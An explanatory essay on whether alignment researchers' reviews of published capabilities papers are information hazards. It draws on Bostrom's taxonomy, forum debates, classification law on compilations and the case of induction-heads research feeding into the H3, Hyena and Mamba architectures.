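# Information hazards in reviewing machine learning capabilities papers for alignment research

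## What do alignment researchers review, and what is the worry?

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Alignment research aims to make those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers read a good deal of capabilities research, and some of them publish annotated reading lists, surveys, or syntheses of several papers. Such a text, when written for alignment purposes, is a capabilities review. The worry is that it may also help the people who are building more capable systems, even if every paper in it is already public.

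A small example comes from LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of alignment. In *Stuff I found online* (2023), a pseudonymous user called the gears to ascension gathered material that seemed too little known among people working on AI safety. One of this user's reading lists begins with a notice that there were more "high-impact-on-capabilities" links that the user did not feel comfortable sharing widely. Some labs could get them by private message. The user then conceded that the papers were public, so withholding the links "barely has any impact".

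The two halves of that notice are hard to reconcile. If withholding the links does almost nothing, then posting them would also have done almost nothing, and it is hard to see why the author was uncomfortable. The discomfort makes sense only if a list of public papers carries information that a reader cannot easily get from the papers one by one. Here, the author withheld the judgement that these papers, out of the thousands that appear every year, matter for capabilities.

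The part that the author published is mild. It lists about two dozen papers, some under headings such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property). It includes most of the abstracts and a note on how likely the author was to read each paper, from "definitely" down to "iffy". The verdicts are quick. A paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, gets a "meh" for being just a capabilities paper. On a paper by Downey, Dai and colleagues about language models that memorise private text, the author writes that differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any single record, doesn't work yet. According to the abstract copied below that note, differential privacy reliably prevented memorisation but required more computation and reduced performance. So a reviewer's notes add claims that aren't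 in the papers, and those claims are sometimes wrong.

LessWrong's *Academic Papers* tag, for posts that link to or discuss published work, includes more careful reviews. Examples are a notice of Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence and a January 2025 "paper club" post about research on modular arithmetic.

### Why alignment researchers read capabilities papers

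One reason alignment researchers review capabilities papers is to foresee what systems will be able to do. For example, in an old paper on the reading list, Gontier, Sinha and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to write logical proofs, then tested them on problems longer than those in the training data. The models had trouble with the longer problems, but generalised better after training on longer, exhaustive proofs. These results give an alignment researcher some idea of how far a model's reasoning extends beyond what it has seen, but they also give a hint about training data to anyone who simply wants a better reasoner. Nobody needs that hint any more, but a reviewer summarising the results for the alignment researcher would have had trouble leaving it out.

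Alignment researchers also have to study the methods that developers actually use, since a safety technique for systems that nobody builds is of limited interest. Hagendorff and Fabi, also on the list, wrote about language models that learn to summarise texts from human feedback. People judge summaries, and developers use the judgements to train a second model (the reward model) to predict what people will prefer. They then use the reward model to improve the summariser. Hagendorff and Fabi suggested better ways of collecting the judgements, which they could hardly have done without knowing each step of the procedure.

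Alignment researchers also study failures. Controllers that use reinforcement learning to turn raw images directly into actions are known to misbehave when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Wu, Sibai and colleagues developed a way to certify that a controller stays safe under such changes. Work like this depends on knowing which part of a training method allows the failure, and the method is usually described in a capabilities paper. Much of the reading list falls between alignment and capabilities research, and some entries are hard to assign to either field.

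### Information hazards

The term for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will do harm or enable someone to do it. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes the mistaken note on differential privacy, though that note might still waste a reader's time.

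Convergence Analysis' 2020 explainer *What are information hazards?* points out that, because an information hazard is a risk of harm, the label can fit a paper about a technology that looks dangerous when the paper comes out but later proves harmless. The explainer's author added in the comments that publishing an information hazard may still do more good than harm. Calling a review an information hazard therefore means that it could do damage, but doesn't settle whether its author should publish it.

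Bostrom sorted information hazards by how the information travels, and three of his types matter most for reviews. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something can be done already helps anyone else who wants to do it. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to ideas or data that are already public. In Bostrom's example, defenders who constantly discuss viral attacks signal to an attacker that viruses are a promising option. Attackers have too many options to investigate them all, so anything that narrows the search helps them.

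The withheld links partly fit Bostrom's description of an attention hazard, since the data and ideas in them were already public. But Bostrom explained attention hazards with an adversary who is looking for a way to cause harm, and capabilities researchers are mostly looking for ways to make their models work better. Their case fits the development hazard, which comes from the same paper's second classification, by effect rather than by how information is transmitted. In a development hazard, progress in a field gives people new abilities, and these have bad consequences that don't depend on any particular enemy. Bostrom had in mind the physicists who entered their profession for the joy of discovery and later found themselves complicit in the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the worry is right, a capabilities review does harm by drawing attention to ideas that then advance the field.

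This combination is harder to assess than the case of the single attacker. The reviewer has to consider a whole field, many of whose members are reading the same papers anyway, and harms that would arrive through a long chain of other people's work. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm but explicitly left aside how common or serious they are, so his work helps little in estimating the size of the effect. He warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since people who notice an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A public notice about withheld links carries a little of that risk, though the gears to ascension gave no clue to what the links were about.

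### Two meanings of "infohazard"

Forum users usually shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it in two senses. In the first, the information harms the person who hears it, as a spoiler for a novel does. In the second, the information harms other people once it spreads, though the person who hears it may benefit. The wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, covers both senses, and its examples include a formula for making cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, the secrecy rules of an AI company, calls the word underspecified because it has both meanings.

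The LessWrong post *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* proposes keeping "infohazard" for things that a listener would ask not to be told, and using "exfohazard" for information that is destructive to society if widely known. An example would be a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person and might even be profitable, but society would much rather that nobody knew it than that everybody did. The post's author chose "exfohazard" after considering "malinfo", "sociohazard" and "outfohazard".

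Some writers have adopted the new word "exfohazard". Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, called practically all ideas and research about AI potentially exfohazardous, and a contributor to the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* explained the word as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". One reader who commented on the proposal had never heard anyone use the word. The reader objected that people in biodefence still use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and that the sense of harm to the hearer is quite uncommon. On this view, "infohazard" should keep Bostrom's meaning and the rarer meaning should get a new word.

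Whichever term is used, the only concern with capabilities reviews is harm to others. A warning at the top of a review protects nobody, because the readers it would need to stop are the ones with the most to gain from reading on. Spoiler warnings, by contrast, work because readers want to be protected and will look away. The writer of a capabilities review therefore has to take any precautions before publishing it.

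### What counts as harm

Whether a review does harm depends on what it adds and to whom, and three terms help to keep these questions apart.

A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in capabilities caused by work done for safety. For example, a team might train a model to follow instructions so that people can control it more easily, and find that it now has a much better product. Reviews can have capabilities externalities as well as experiments. The forum user the gears to ascension seems to have grown more worried about them over time. In a profile that includes a notice last updated in December 2024, the user says they would generally prefer people to share fewer ideas in public about doing anything useful with current AI. That includes ideas about "weak alignment" as well as capability, except for insights that clarify the deeper problem enough to offset the damage.

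Differential progress is the advance of safety relative to the advance of capabilities. A review that saves alignment researchers a month and capabilities researchers two months moves both fields forward but leaves safety further behind. Leake thought this outcome likely for most publications about AI, because many more people work on capabilities, they have far more resources, and building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence. This general argument does not show that a given text helps one side more than the other. Dan H, a machine learning researcher commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who claim their empirical work improves safety differentially should demonstrate the improvement empirically. He thought common sense was too unreliable a guide to deep learning, and admitted that he still did not understand why some of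 his own papers' methods work. His standard was meant for experiments and is awkward to apply to a literature review, which has no result of its own to measure. But his doubt about common sense also applies to a reviewer's guess that a summary is harmless.

The counterfactual effect of a publication is the difference it makes compared with not publishing. If a lab's engineers would have found a useful paper on their own within a week, a review that shows it to them today saves them only that week, however valuable the paper is. This is why withholding public links was conceded to have hardly any impact. The argument gives good reason to expect small effects from lists of famous papers, but it is weaker for papers that few people have noticed, which the gears to ascension was collecting.

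### Reviewing, reading and publishing

When someone runs an experiment and finds a faster way to train a network, the question is whether to release that new finding. A reviewer works with findings that others have already released, and adds a selection, an opinion about which results hold up, and sometimes a connection between them. The boundary between reviewing and producing new results is not always sharp. A reviewer who reruns an experiment to check whether it replicates has produced a result, and a connection that no earlier author drew may be a new idea.

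In the discussion of the Convergence Analysis post, a reader asked whether several ideas could be hazardous together though none was hazardous alone. The post's author thought so, in a sense, and gave the example of early nuclear physics research, some of which would probably have been almost purely beneficial if certain other discoveries had never followed. But the author preferred to call each piece a hazard by itself, given the chance that the others would be discovered. If that is right, a set of capabilities papers carries risk before anyone reviews it, and a reviewer can add to that risk by connecting the ideas sooner than would otherwise happen.

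The attention hazard begins when a reviewer shares their notes with other people. An alignment researcher who studies fifty capabilities papers and keeps the notes private can use that knowledge in alignment work without passing on a ranking or a synthesis to anyone else. Sharing can range from a conversation with a colleague to a post on an open forum, and the number of readers is only a rough guide to the risk. The gears to ascension kept the links off the forum and offered them to "some labs", without naming the labs. That is a much smaller audience than LessWrong's, but a private message to a lab with the staff and computing power to act on a capabilities paper could matter more than a public post that hundreds of people skim.

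## How can a review of published papers speed up capabilities?

A review of published papers contains no secrets, so it could speed up capabilities research only by saving readers work or changing what they work on. This could happen in five ways. A reviewer can pick out the few papers that matter (selection), report which results hold up (verification), or point out which results work together (combination). A reviewer can also explain a method, including its settings, clearly enough for others to use it (translation), or show that a respected group takes an idea seriously (endorsement). One paragraph of a review can do several of these at once. They are worth separating because the obvious objection, that everything in the review is already public, is much stronger against some than against others.

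### Selection

Selecting papers is useful only if they differ a lot in value. If every paper offered the same small improvement, a team could start with any of them.

The best available measurements suggest that some innovations improve efficiency far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of about a decade of efficiency gains in training language models. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computation. When they trained small models and varied one component at a time, most changes produced gains of less than twofold.

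Gundlach and colleagues then looked at how different designs improve with scale, and two changes stood out. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time. The other was the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the rule for splitting a training budget between a bigger model and more data. At 2023 training budgets, they estimate a total gain over LSTMs of about 3,360-fold, to which transformers contribute a factor of 352 and the new budget rule a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total.

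That figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The total also falls short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from better data or many small innovations. Even if all of it did, the two big changes would still account for just over 70% of the gain on the same scale. The study doesn't cover recent progress in reinforcement learning, where the pattern may differ.

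A few papers probably matter far more than the rest, but a reviewer may not be able to tell which. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling are now so famous that listing them would help nobody, so a reviewer would have had to spot them early to make a difference. This is hard because a large improvement can look much smaller in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and they extrapolate to about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Chinchilla's scaling rule would have been even harder to spot. It trains models about as well as Kaplan's earlier rule at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, and the two diverge only beyond that range, so small experiments would have given no reason to prefer the new one. A reviewer who works from published small-scale results is therefore better placed to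 sort through the many modest improvements than to find the next very large one.

### The value of a shortlist

A review that picks out the useful papers could save a team years of testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 papers propose improvements, only 10 of them matter, and a team can test 50 ideas a year. If the team chooses at random, 1% of its tests succeed and it finds one useful idea every two years on average. If a reviewer publishes a shortlist of 40 papers that contains 8 of the 10, the success rate rises to 20%. The team could test the whole list in under ten months, whereas finding eight useful ideas at random would take about sixteen years.

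No competent team chooses ideas at random, though. Suppose the team already has a filter, such as an experienced engineer or an AI system that reads the literature, and 10% of the ideas it lets through are useful. The team would then need about 80 tests to find eight useful ideas. The shortlist cuts this to 40, a twofold gain instead of the twentyfold gain over choosing at random.

If the team already knows 7 of the 8 useful ideas on the shortlist, it can learn only one new useful idea from it. To find that idea, the team may have to test up to 33 unfamiliar entries, 32 of which are worthless. That 3% hit rate is lower than the team's own, so the team might reasonably ignore the shortlist.

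The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Across the three cases, the effect of the same shortlist ranges from enormous to negligible depending on what the reader already knows, so a reviewer can't judge the hazard from the text alone. Leading developers have probably tested much of any list an outsider could compile, so smaller or newer developers may gain more from such a list.

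A developer who learns about a technique does not necessarily benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer with a budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, less than a millionth of their 2023 figure, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20. They conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts economists' conventional model of AI progress with an extreme case. The conventional model multiplies the quality of the algorithms by the amount of training compute, so a better algorithm helps every developer in proportion. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them.

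Small developers may therefore learn the most from a review, but they may have too little computing power to make much use of it. On this reasoning, the most worrying reader is a newcomer with a lot of computing power and little experience, such as a large company that enters the field late. Nobody seems to have measured how much such newcomers learn from public reviews.

### Verification

The invented team had a big advantage over real teams because its tests gave clear results. In practice, it takes work to find out whether a published improvement is real, and many aren't, at least outside the setting where their inventors tested them.

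In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why developers had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer. They rebuilt the changes in a single codebase at Google, trained each one with the same settings as an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters, and compared the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Of the 51 variants in their main table of results, only 15 finished the initial training with a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) than the ordinary transformer, and several of those were larger or slower. Most of the changes that helped were either minor or had originated in the same codebase.

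Narang and colleagues checked whether bad implementation or a lack of tuning might explain the other changes' poor results. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the implementation was correct. The team also tested 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a design that had performed disappointingly. Two beat the first attempt, but none matched the ordinary transformer.

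Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, which tested newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Their count of 20 methods includes the unmodified baseline, so they made 19 comparisons. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six changes beat it by more than two standard deviations. But with 19 comparisons a few are likely to look good by chance, and only two changes passed a stricter test that allows for this. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

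Zhao and colleagues also found that loss, the usual measure of success, can be misleading. Two of the changes came within about 3% of the baseline's loss but scored 6 and 16 percentage points lower than the baseline on a set of practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues estimated that only about five of the more than 40 variants in the 2021 study were meaningful improvements, although 15 had a lower loss.

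If about one published change in ten works in a fair test, a reliable list of the ones that work spares its reader about nine failed trials for every success. A list of failures also helps, because it leaves fewer changes to test. The value of either list depends on how much compute a trial takes. Each of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs used eight AI chips for about 16 hours, which is trivial for a leading lab but noticeable for a small team or an academic group. A leading lab would probably repeat the test anyway, since a change that works in one codebase often fails in another.

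Most alignment researchers who write reviews don't train models to check the results they read about. Repeating the findings of a study like that of Narang and colleagues adds very little, because the study is public and well known. Reviewers can add more by gathering evidence scattered across appendices, failed replications and forum comments, or by drawing on their own experience of what works. Their verdicts can also be wrong, as the reading list's dismissal of differential privacy was.

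### Combination

Developers usually adopt several improvements at once, so they also need to know how much those improvements help in combination. Papers that introduce a single method seldom report this. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each change separately, then multiplied those gains to predict a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM. The actual gain from using all the changes together was 7.9-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so a team that adopts all of them gains much less than it would expect from the individual papers.

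Zhao and colleagues also tested a few pairings. At 1.2 billion parameters, one pair of standard components did slightly worse than one of the two alone. At 3 billion parameters, the same pair came first among the ten models that finished training. These were single runs with small differences between them, and they warn against reading much into the exact order. Even so, the result would have been hard to predict from papers on the separate components.

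The number of possible combinations of techniques grows quickly. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and more than 1,000 sets of two or more. A reviewer who can say that three of them work well together, and that another two have the same effect, removes a large part of that search. The connection may itself be a discovery. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two separate medical literatures and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. If the idea behind such a connection is harmful, it is an idea hazard as well as an attention hazard, in Bostrom's terms.

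But a reviewer who has only read the papers can't easily tell which techniques combine well. Gundlach and colleagues found the overlap through experiments. Unless someone has already tested a combination, a reviewer's suggestion is a guess that the reader still has to check. A guess from someone with good judgement can help by narrowing down what to test, but it is much less useful than a combination already shown to work.

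### Translation

A method can fail even for skilled researchers because one setting is wrong. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple and very old procedure for training networks, was inherently worse for transformers than a newer one called Adam. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD when each training step used more than 128 examples. But they cite a 2025 study in which Srećković and colleagues found only a very small gap between the two procedures once the settings were right.

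The Kaplan scaling rule was wrong for similarly mundane reasons. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models Kaplan's group had used, some parameters it had left out of its count, and a fixed "warmup", the opening phase of training in which the size of the adjustments gradually increases. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who followed the mistaken rule at 2023 budgets would have needed 3.7 times as much computation for the same result.

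Implementation details can matter as much as settings. Zhao and colleagues tested one method whose inventors had reported success in a far larger model. The shared code didn't support part of the original design, so they built a partial version, which did worse than the baseline at the smaller of their two model sizes and failed to train at the larger. An engineer who worked from a short summary could easily leave out the same part and give up on the method.

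A clear account with working settings can determine whether a technique gets used at all. If the settings come from the reviewer's own trials, they weren't public before, and they are a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. Explanations without settings can help too, including those that safety researchers produce for their own purposes. For example, the designers of H3, a language model architecture from 2022, drew on interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally.

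This route may matter less than it seems. Narang and colleagues argued that a truly useful improvement should work without much retuning, and the simple changes that helped in their tests mostly did. Fragile methods most need a careful guide, and they may be the least worth adopting. Large labs also employ people who are good at finding settings, so a guide would again mainly help teams without such people.

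### Endorsement

A review also reveals what its author finds interesting. This hardly matters for most authors, but it may matter for an AI company such as Conjecture, whose *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) lists five disclosures that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are disclosures of new code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. The other two concern published techniques. Staff shouldn't let outsiders know that Conjecture has used such a technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so.

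In both cases the technique is public and only Conjecture's connection with it is secret. Conjecture's stated reason was that disclosing the connection draws more attention to ideas that do harm on average.

If outsiders learn that a company has used a technique successfully, they know that it works outside its inventors' code. Many published improvements don't, so this information is valuable and amounts to verification. If outsiders learn that a company is merely interested, they know only that some well-informed people think the technique is worth trying. This is purely an attention hazard, but it could still shift effort, because a lab choosing among hundreds of candidate ideas has few better clues than what other labs are choosing.

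Conjecture's policy is a precaution, and it cites no case in which such a disclosure sped anyone up. The size of the effect must depend on who endorses the paper. A pseudonymous user who marks a paper as one they will "definitely" read is unlikely to redirect a research programme. An alignment researcher at a leading AI company has more reason for care, because readers may take the researcher's choice of papers as a hint about what colleagues are building. Even criticism can have this effect, since a respected researcher who calls a technique dangerously powerful also tells capabilities researchers that it is worth a look.

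### The objection that everything is already public

The simplest objection is that a review makes little counterfactual difference, because the papers are easy to find and a lab can compile anything an alignment researcher can.

Officials who handle government secrets have argued about the same problem for decades. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter by a US classification specialist that began as a 1992 article, contains a strong version of the objection. It argues that an adversary who can obtain every item in a compilation can produce the compilation, and that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does none. When a compilation seems to reveal a secret, the author thought, officials had probably failed earlier to classify one of the pieces.

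The weak step is the sum of zeros, which assumes that a set of items does only as much damage as the items do separately. This fails whenever two harmless facts together imply a harmful one. The author's answer is that someone should have classified one of the facts. That may work for a government that controls them, but it doesn't help a reviewer of machine learning papers, who can't unpublish anything.

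The author applied the argument to only some kinds of compilation, however. A clerk can list all the reports that an agency issued in a year, and the list adds nothing. Other compilations, such as the chapter's examples of technical handbooks and scientific review articles, need an expert to select the reliable items from a larger mass or comment on their accuracy. The expert's judgement is new information, and officials should assess it like any other new information. A competent capabilities review is a compilation of this second kind.

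Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation revealed an additional association or relationship that met the standards for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. The order covered only information that the US government owned, produced or controlled, and it ruled out classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. It therefore didn't apply to a forum post about transformers, but it does show that people who protect secrets professionally think a compilation can be more sensitive than its parts.

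American courts had been less consistent before the order. In 1976 a federal court made the Department of Defense release a list of unclassified report titles that it had withheld because together they showed the direction of its research. In 1982 an appeals court allowed the Army to withhold ratings for its 168 major combat units, even though an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The court accepted that the full set was more sensitive, though the chapter's author thought the court decided mostly on other grounds.

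The executive order's test, whether the compilation reveals something that the individual items don't, works well for capabilities reviews. Endorsement easily meets the test, because no published paper shows that a particular group has taken an interest in it. Combination meets it when the connection is both new and correct, which is probably rare. Verification meets it when the reviewer has run tests or gathered scattered evidence, but not when the reviewer only repeats what a famous replication study found.

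It is harder to say whether selection and translation give readers new information. An expert who picks out obscure papers reveals a judgement that some readers couldn't have made for themselves, though a list of well-known papers reveals nothing. A good engineer could often work out everything in a clear explanation of a published method from the paper and its code, but the explanation saves time.

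The classification specialist decided that saved effort alone could not justify keeping a compilation secret if making it took labour but no expertise. That rule is reasonable for deciding what counts as a secret, but it fits the worry about AI less well, because that worry is largely about speed. If a clear review lets a well-funded newcomer do in one month what would otherwise have taken three, capabilities have advanced sooner, even though everything the newcomer learned was already in print.

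## What evidence shows that collecting or explaining knowledge speeds others up?

The best-documented case in AI involves an explanation rather than a review. In March 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a mechanism inside language models, hoping that understanding such mechanisms would help with safety problems. By December, another group had used their account to design a different kind of language model. Alignment researchers have cited the episode in arguments about what they should publish, and the papers involved show fairly well which ideas contributed to the new design.

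### Induction heads

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Transformers do this partly with attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, a type of attention head that continues patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat".

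Two heads in different layers of the network produce this behaviour together. The earlier head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head attends to a token marked as following "cat", which is "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model isn't just repeating common phrases from its training.

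Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. In-context learning improved sharply during the same early phase in which induction heads formed. They considered the evidence strong and causal for small, simplified models but only correlational for large ones.

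A later experiment supports them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models predicting made-up sequences, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, did far worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The 2022 explanation was therefore incomplete, but it described an important mechanism, which is also why it was useful to people with other aims.

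### What H3 took from the explanation

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every token with every earlier one. State space models need less because they instead update a fixed-size summary of the text so far, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

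They used two small tests inspired by the induction heads paper. In the first, a model reads a string of arbitrary symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second test, associative recall, the model sees several pairs and has to supply the second member of a pair when shown the first. Transformers solved both perfectly. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first test, where guessing would score 5%, and 86% and 78% on the second.

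Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models couldn't reliably recall what came after a particular event and couldn't compare tokens from different parts of a text. Their new design, H3, can do both. One state space model stores recent tokens, another can store a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals together lets the network check whether two tokens match. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on two tests of these abilities.

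H3 also predicted ordinary text better than older state space models did. Its perplexity, the usual measure, on which lower is better, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for the transformer. Fu and colleagues had used an explanation of how transformers recall earlier text to build that ability into a state space model. Of the five routes by which a review might help, this is closest to translation, although they translated an explanation of a model's behaviour rather than a published method.

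The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example its author knew of, and stressed that it saves computation. For a text of n tokens, the computation required grows as n squared for attention and as n log n for H3. Going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 therefore multiplies the computation by 64 for attention and by about 10 for H3.

That saving came from the fast Fourier transform, a 1960s algorithm that state space models already used, and not from the induction heads paper. The models still ran slower than transformers because they made poor use of AI chips, so Fu and colleagues also wrote faster software, borrowing ideas from earlier work on speeding up attention. The interpretability research helped them improve quality by showing what a more efficient model would have to do before anyone would want to use it.

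Even the gain in quality looks smaller in some of Fu and colleagues' other results. When they put two ordinary attention layers into H3, perplexity fell to 19.6, which beat the transformer. The same kind of hybrid, built from the older design that had scored 7% on the marker test, reached 19.8. With two attention layers present, H3's special abilities therefore lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points, presumably because the attention layers were already doing the recall. Their largest models were hybrids too. A small H3 model without attention averaged 40% on a set of language understanding tasks, compared with about 50% for similar transformers and 54% for the hybrid.

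### From Hyena to Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 into a family of designs. They too used recall and induction tests to work out which properties of attention a replacement would need, and added harder versions with longer texts and larger vocabularies. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The new layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

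They write in their acknowledgements, quoted in the forum post, that the work "would not have been possible without" earlier research on how transformers work internally, including the induction heads paper. People are generous in acknowledgements, so the phrase is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the design process the paper describes. However, three of the people who designed H3 also worked on Hyena, so the two papers are better understood as the work of one group pursuing an idea than of two groups that picked it up independently.

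The case study's author, writing in 2023, thought that neither paper would bring powerful AI much closer and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The author still took the example seriously as proof that understanding AI systems better can also make them more capable. A more skeptical commenter replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but none of those advances that they knew of had remained useful as models grew. The commenter cautioned that each failure is weak evidence, because very few advances of any kind remain useful, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

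A stronger candidate appeared in December 2023. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argued that H3 and its relatives share a basic weakness because they process every token by the same fixed rule. Such a model can't retain a name while ignoring an "um". Mamba lets the current token influence the rule, so the model can retain some tokens and ignore others. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena.

The induction task was one of two artificial tasks that guided Mamba's design. After Gu and Dao trained Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, it solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million. None of the other designs they tested worked beyond twice the training length. On ordinary text, Mamba matched a strong type of transformer at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tasks, while a 6.9-billion-parameter transformer averaged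 61.7%.

This line of research has since reached commercial models. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, both from 2025, combine a few attention layers with many layers of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Nvidia kept the combination in Nemotron 3, whose first model came out in December 2025. These are serious products, though not the strongest models of their time, and the companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their designs. The 2023 forecast was right about H3 and Hyena, but their descendants have done better than it suggested.

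### How much of this is owed to interpretability?

The experiments in the Mamba paper suggest that Anthropic's safety research contributed less to Nvidia's products than it might appear.

Gu and Dao trained a series of models with about 350 million parameters, swapping their parts one at a time. The original H3 had a perplexity of 10.30, and Hyena was hardly better at 10.24. Making H3's main state space component selective lowered its perplexity to 8.95, and also replacing H3's arrangement of parts with Mamba's lowered it to 8.69. Selection therefore accounts for about five-sixths of Mamba's improvement over H3.

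Results were similar on an artificial copying task, in which the model had to remember some tokens and skip others that appeared at irregular intervals. H3 scored 57%. A plain state space model with selection, but without the multiplications that H3 used to compare tokens, scored 97%. Using both selection and the multiplications gave 99.7%. On this task, selection mattered more than the multiplications, which were the part of H3 that came most directly from thinking about how attention compares tokens.

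Selection also draws on older ideas. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM have long used gates, which decide at each step how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new input to let in. Gu and Dao proved that a standard gate is a special case of their mechanism and chose some of its details with that connection in mind. Researchers were building state space models for long sequences before the induction heads paper appeared. The associative recall test is even older, and Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper.

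Interpretability research still deserves credit for the diagnosis. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave designers a simple test that state space models failed and a good reason to believe that the failure mattered. The same test later helped motivate selection, so the perplexity figures, which show how much each component improved the model, can't be used to divide credit among the ideas. A good diagnosis can save a research group a lot of time, but state space models were visibly worse than transformers, several people were trying to find out why, and a suitable recall test already existed. The paper most plausibly brought H3 forward somewhat, perhaps by months, and contributed much less to Mamba, though nobody has measured either effect.

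People's estimates of how much interpretability research contributed to H3 tend to depend on what they are defending. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, states without qualification that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, naming H3 and a later design, BASED. He was answering sceptics who think interpretability never improves anything, so he had a reason to count H3 as a success. People who argue on safety grounds for publishing interpretability research openly have a reason to call H3 unimportant.

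Potts also thought interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, a concession that matters more for differential progress. He credited most gains in safety to testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing software well. If he was right on both points, interpretability had by 2025 done more for capabilities than for safety. A commenter on the case study had made much the same point two years earlier and thought researchers should study models' values specifically, since general insights would mostly benefit capabilities research, the larger and easier field. Neither side had many examples, but others replied with alignment techniques that came from interpretability, including a method for steering models that grew out of research on a network trained to play the board game Othello.

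### The dispute over Gwern

H3 shows that an explanation can help capabilities researchers, but Olsson and colleagues were reporting new findings, not reviewing existing papers. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, is the closest thing to a famous capabilities reviewer. His website collects, annotates and comments on a very large number of papers, many about deep learning. He is best known in AI for arguing early that larger models would keep becoming more capable.

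In a forum discussion about whether to publish interpretability research, one participant argued that people who don't set out to advance capabilities needn't worry much about doing so by accident. Another offered Gwern as a counterexample. He didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities, yet he appeared to have affected them substantially, judging by conversations with deep learning researchers who named him as an influence.

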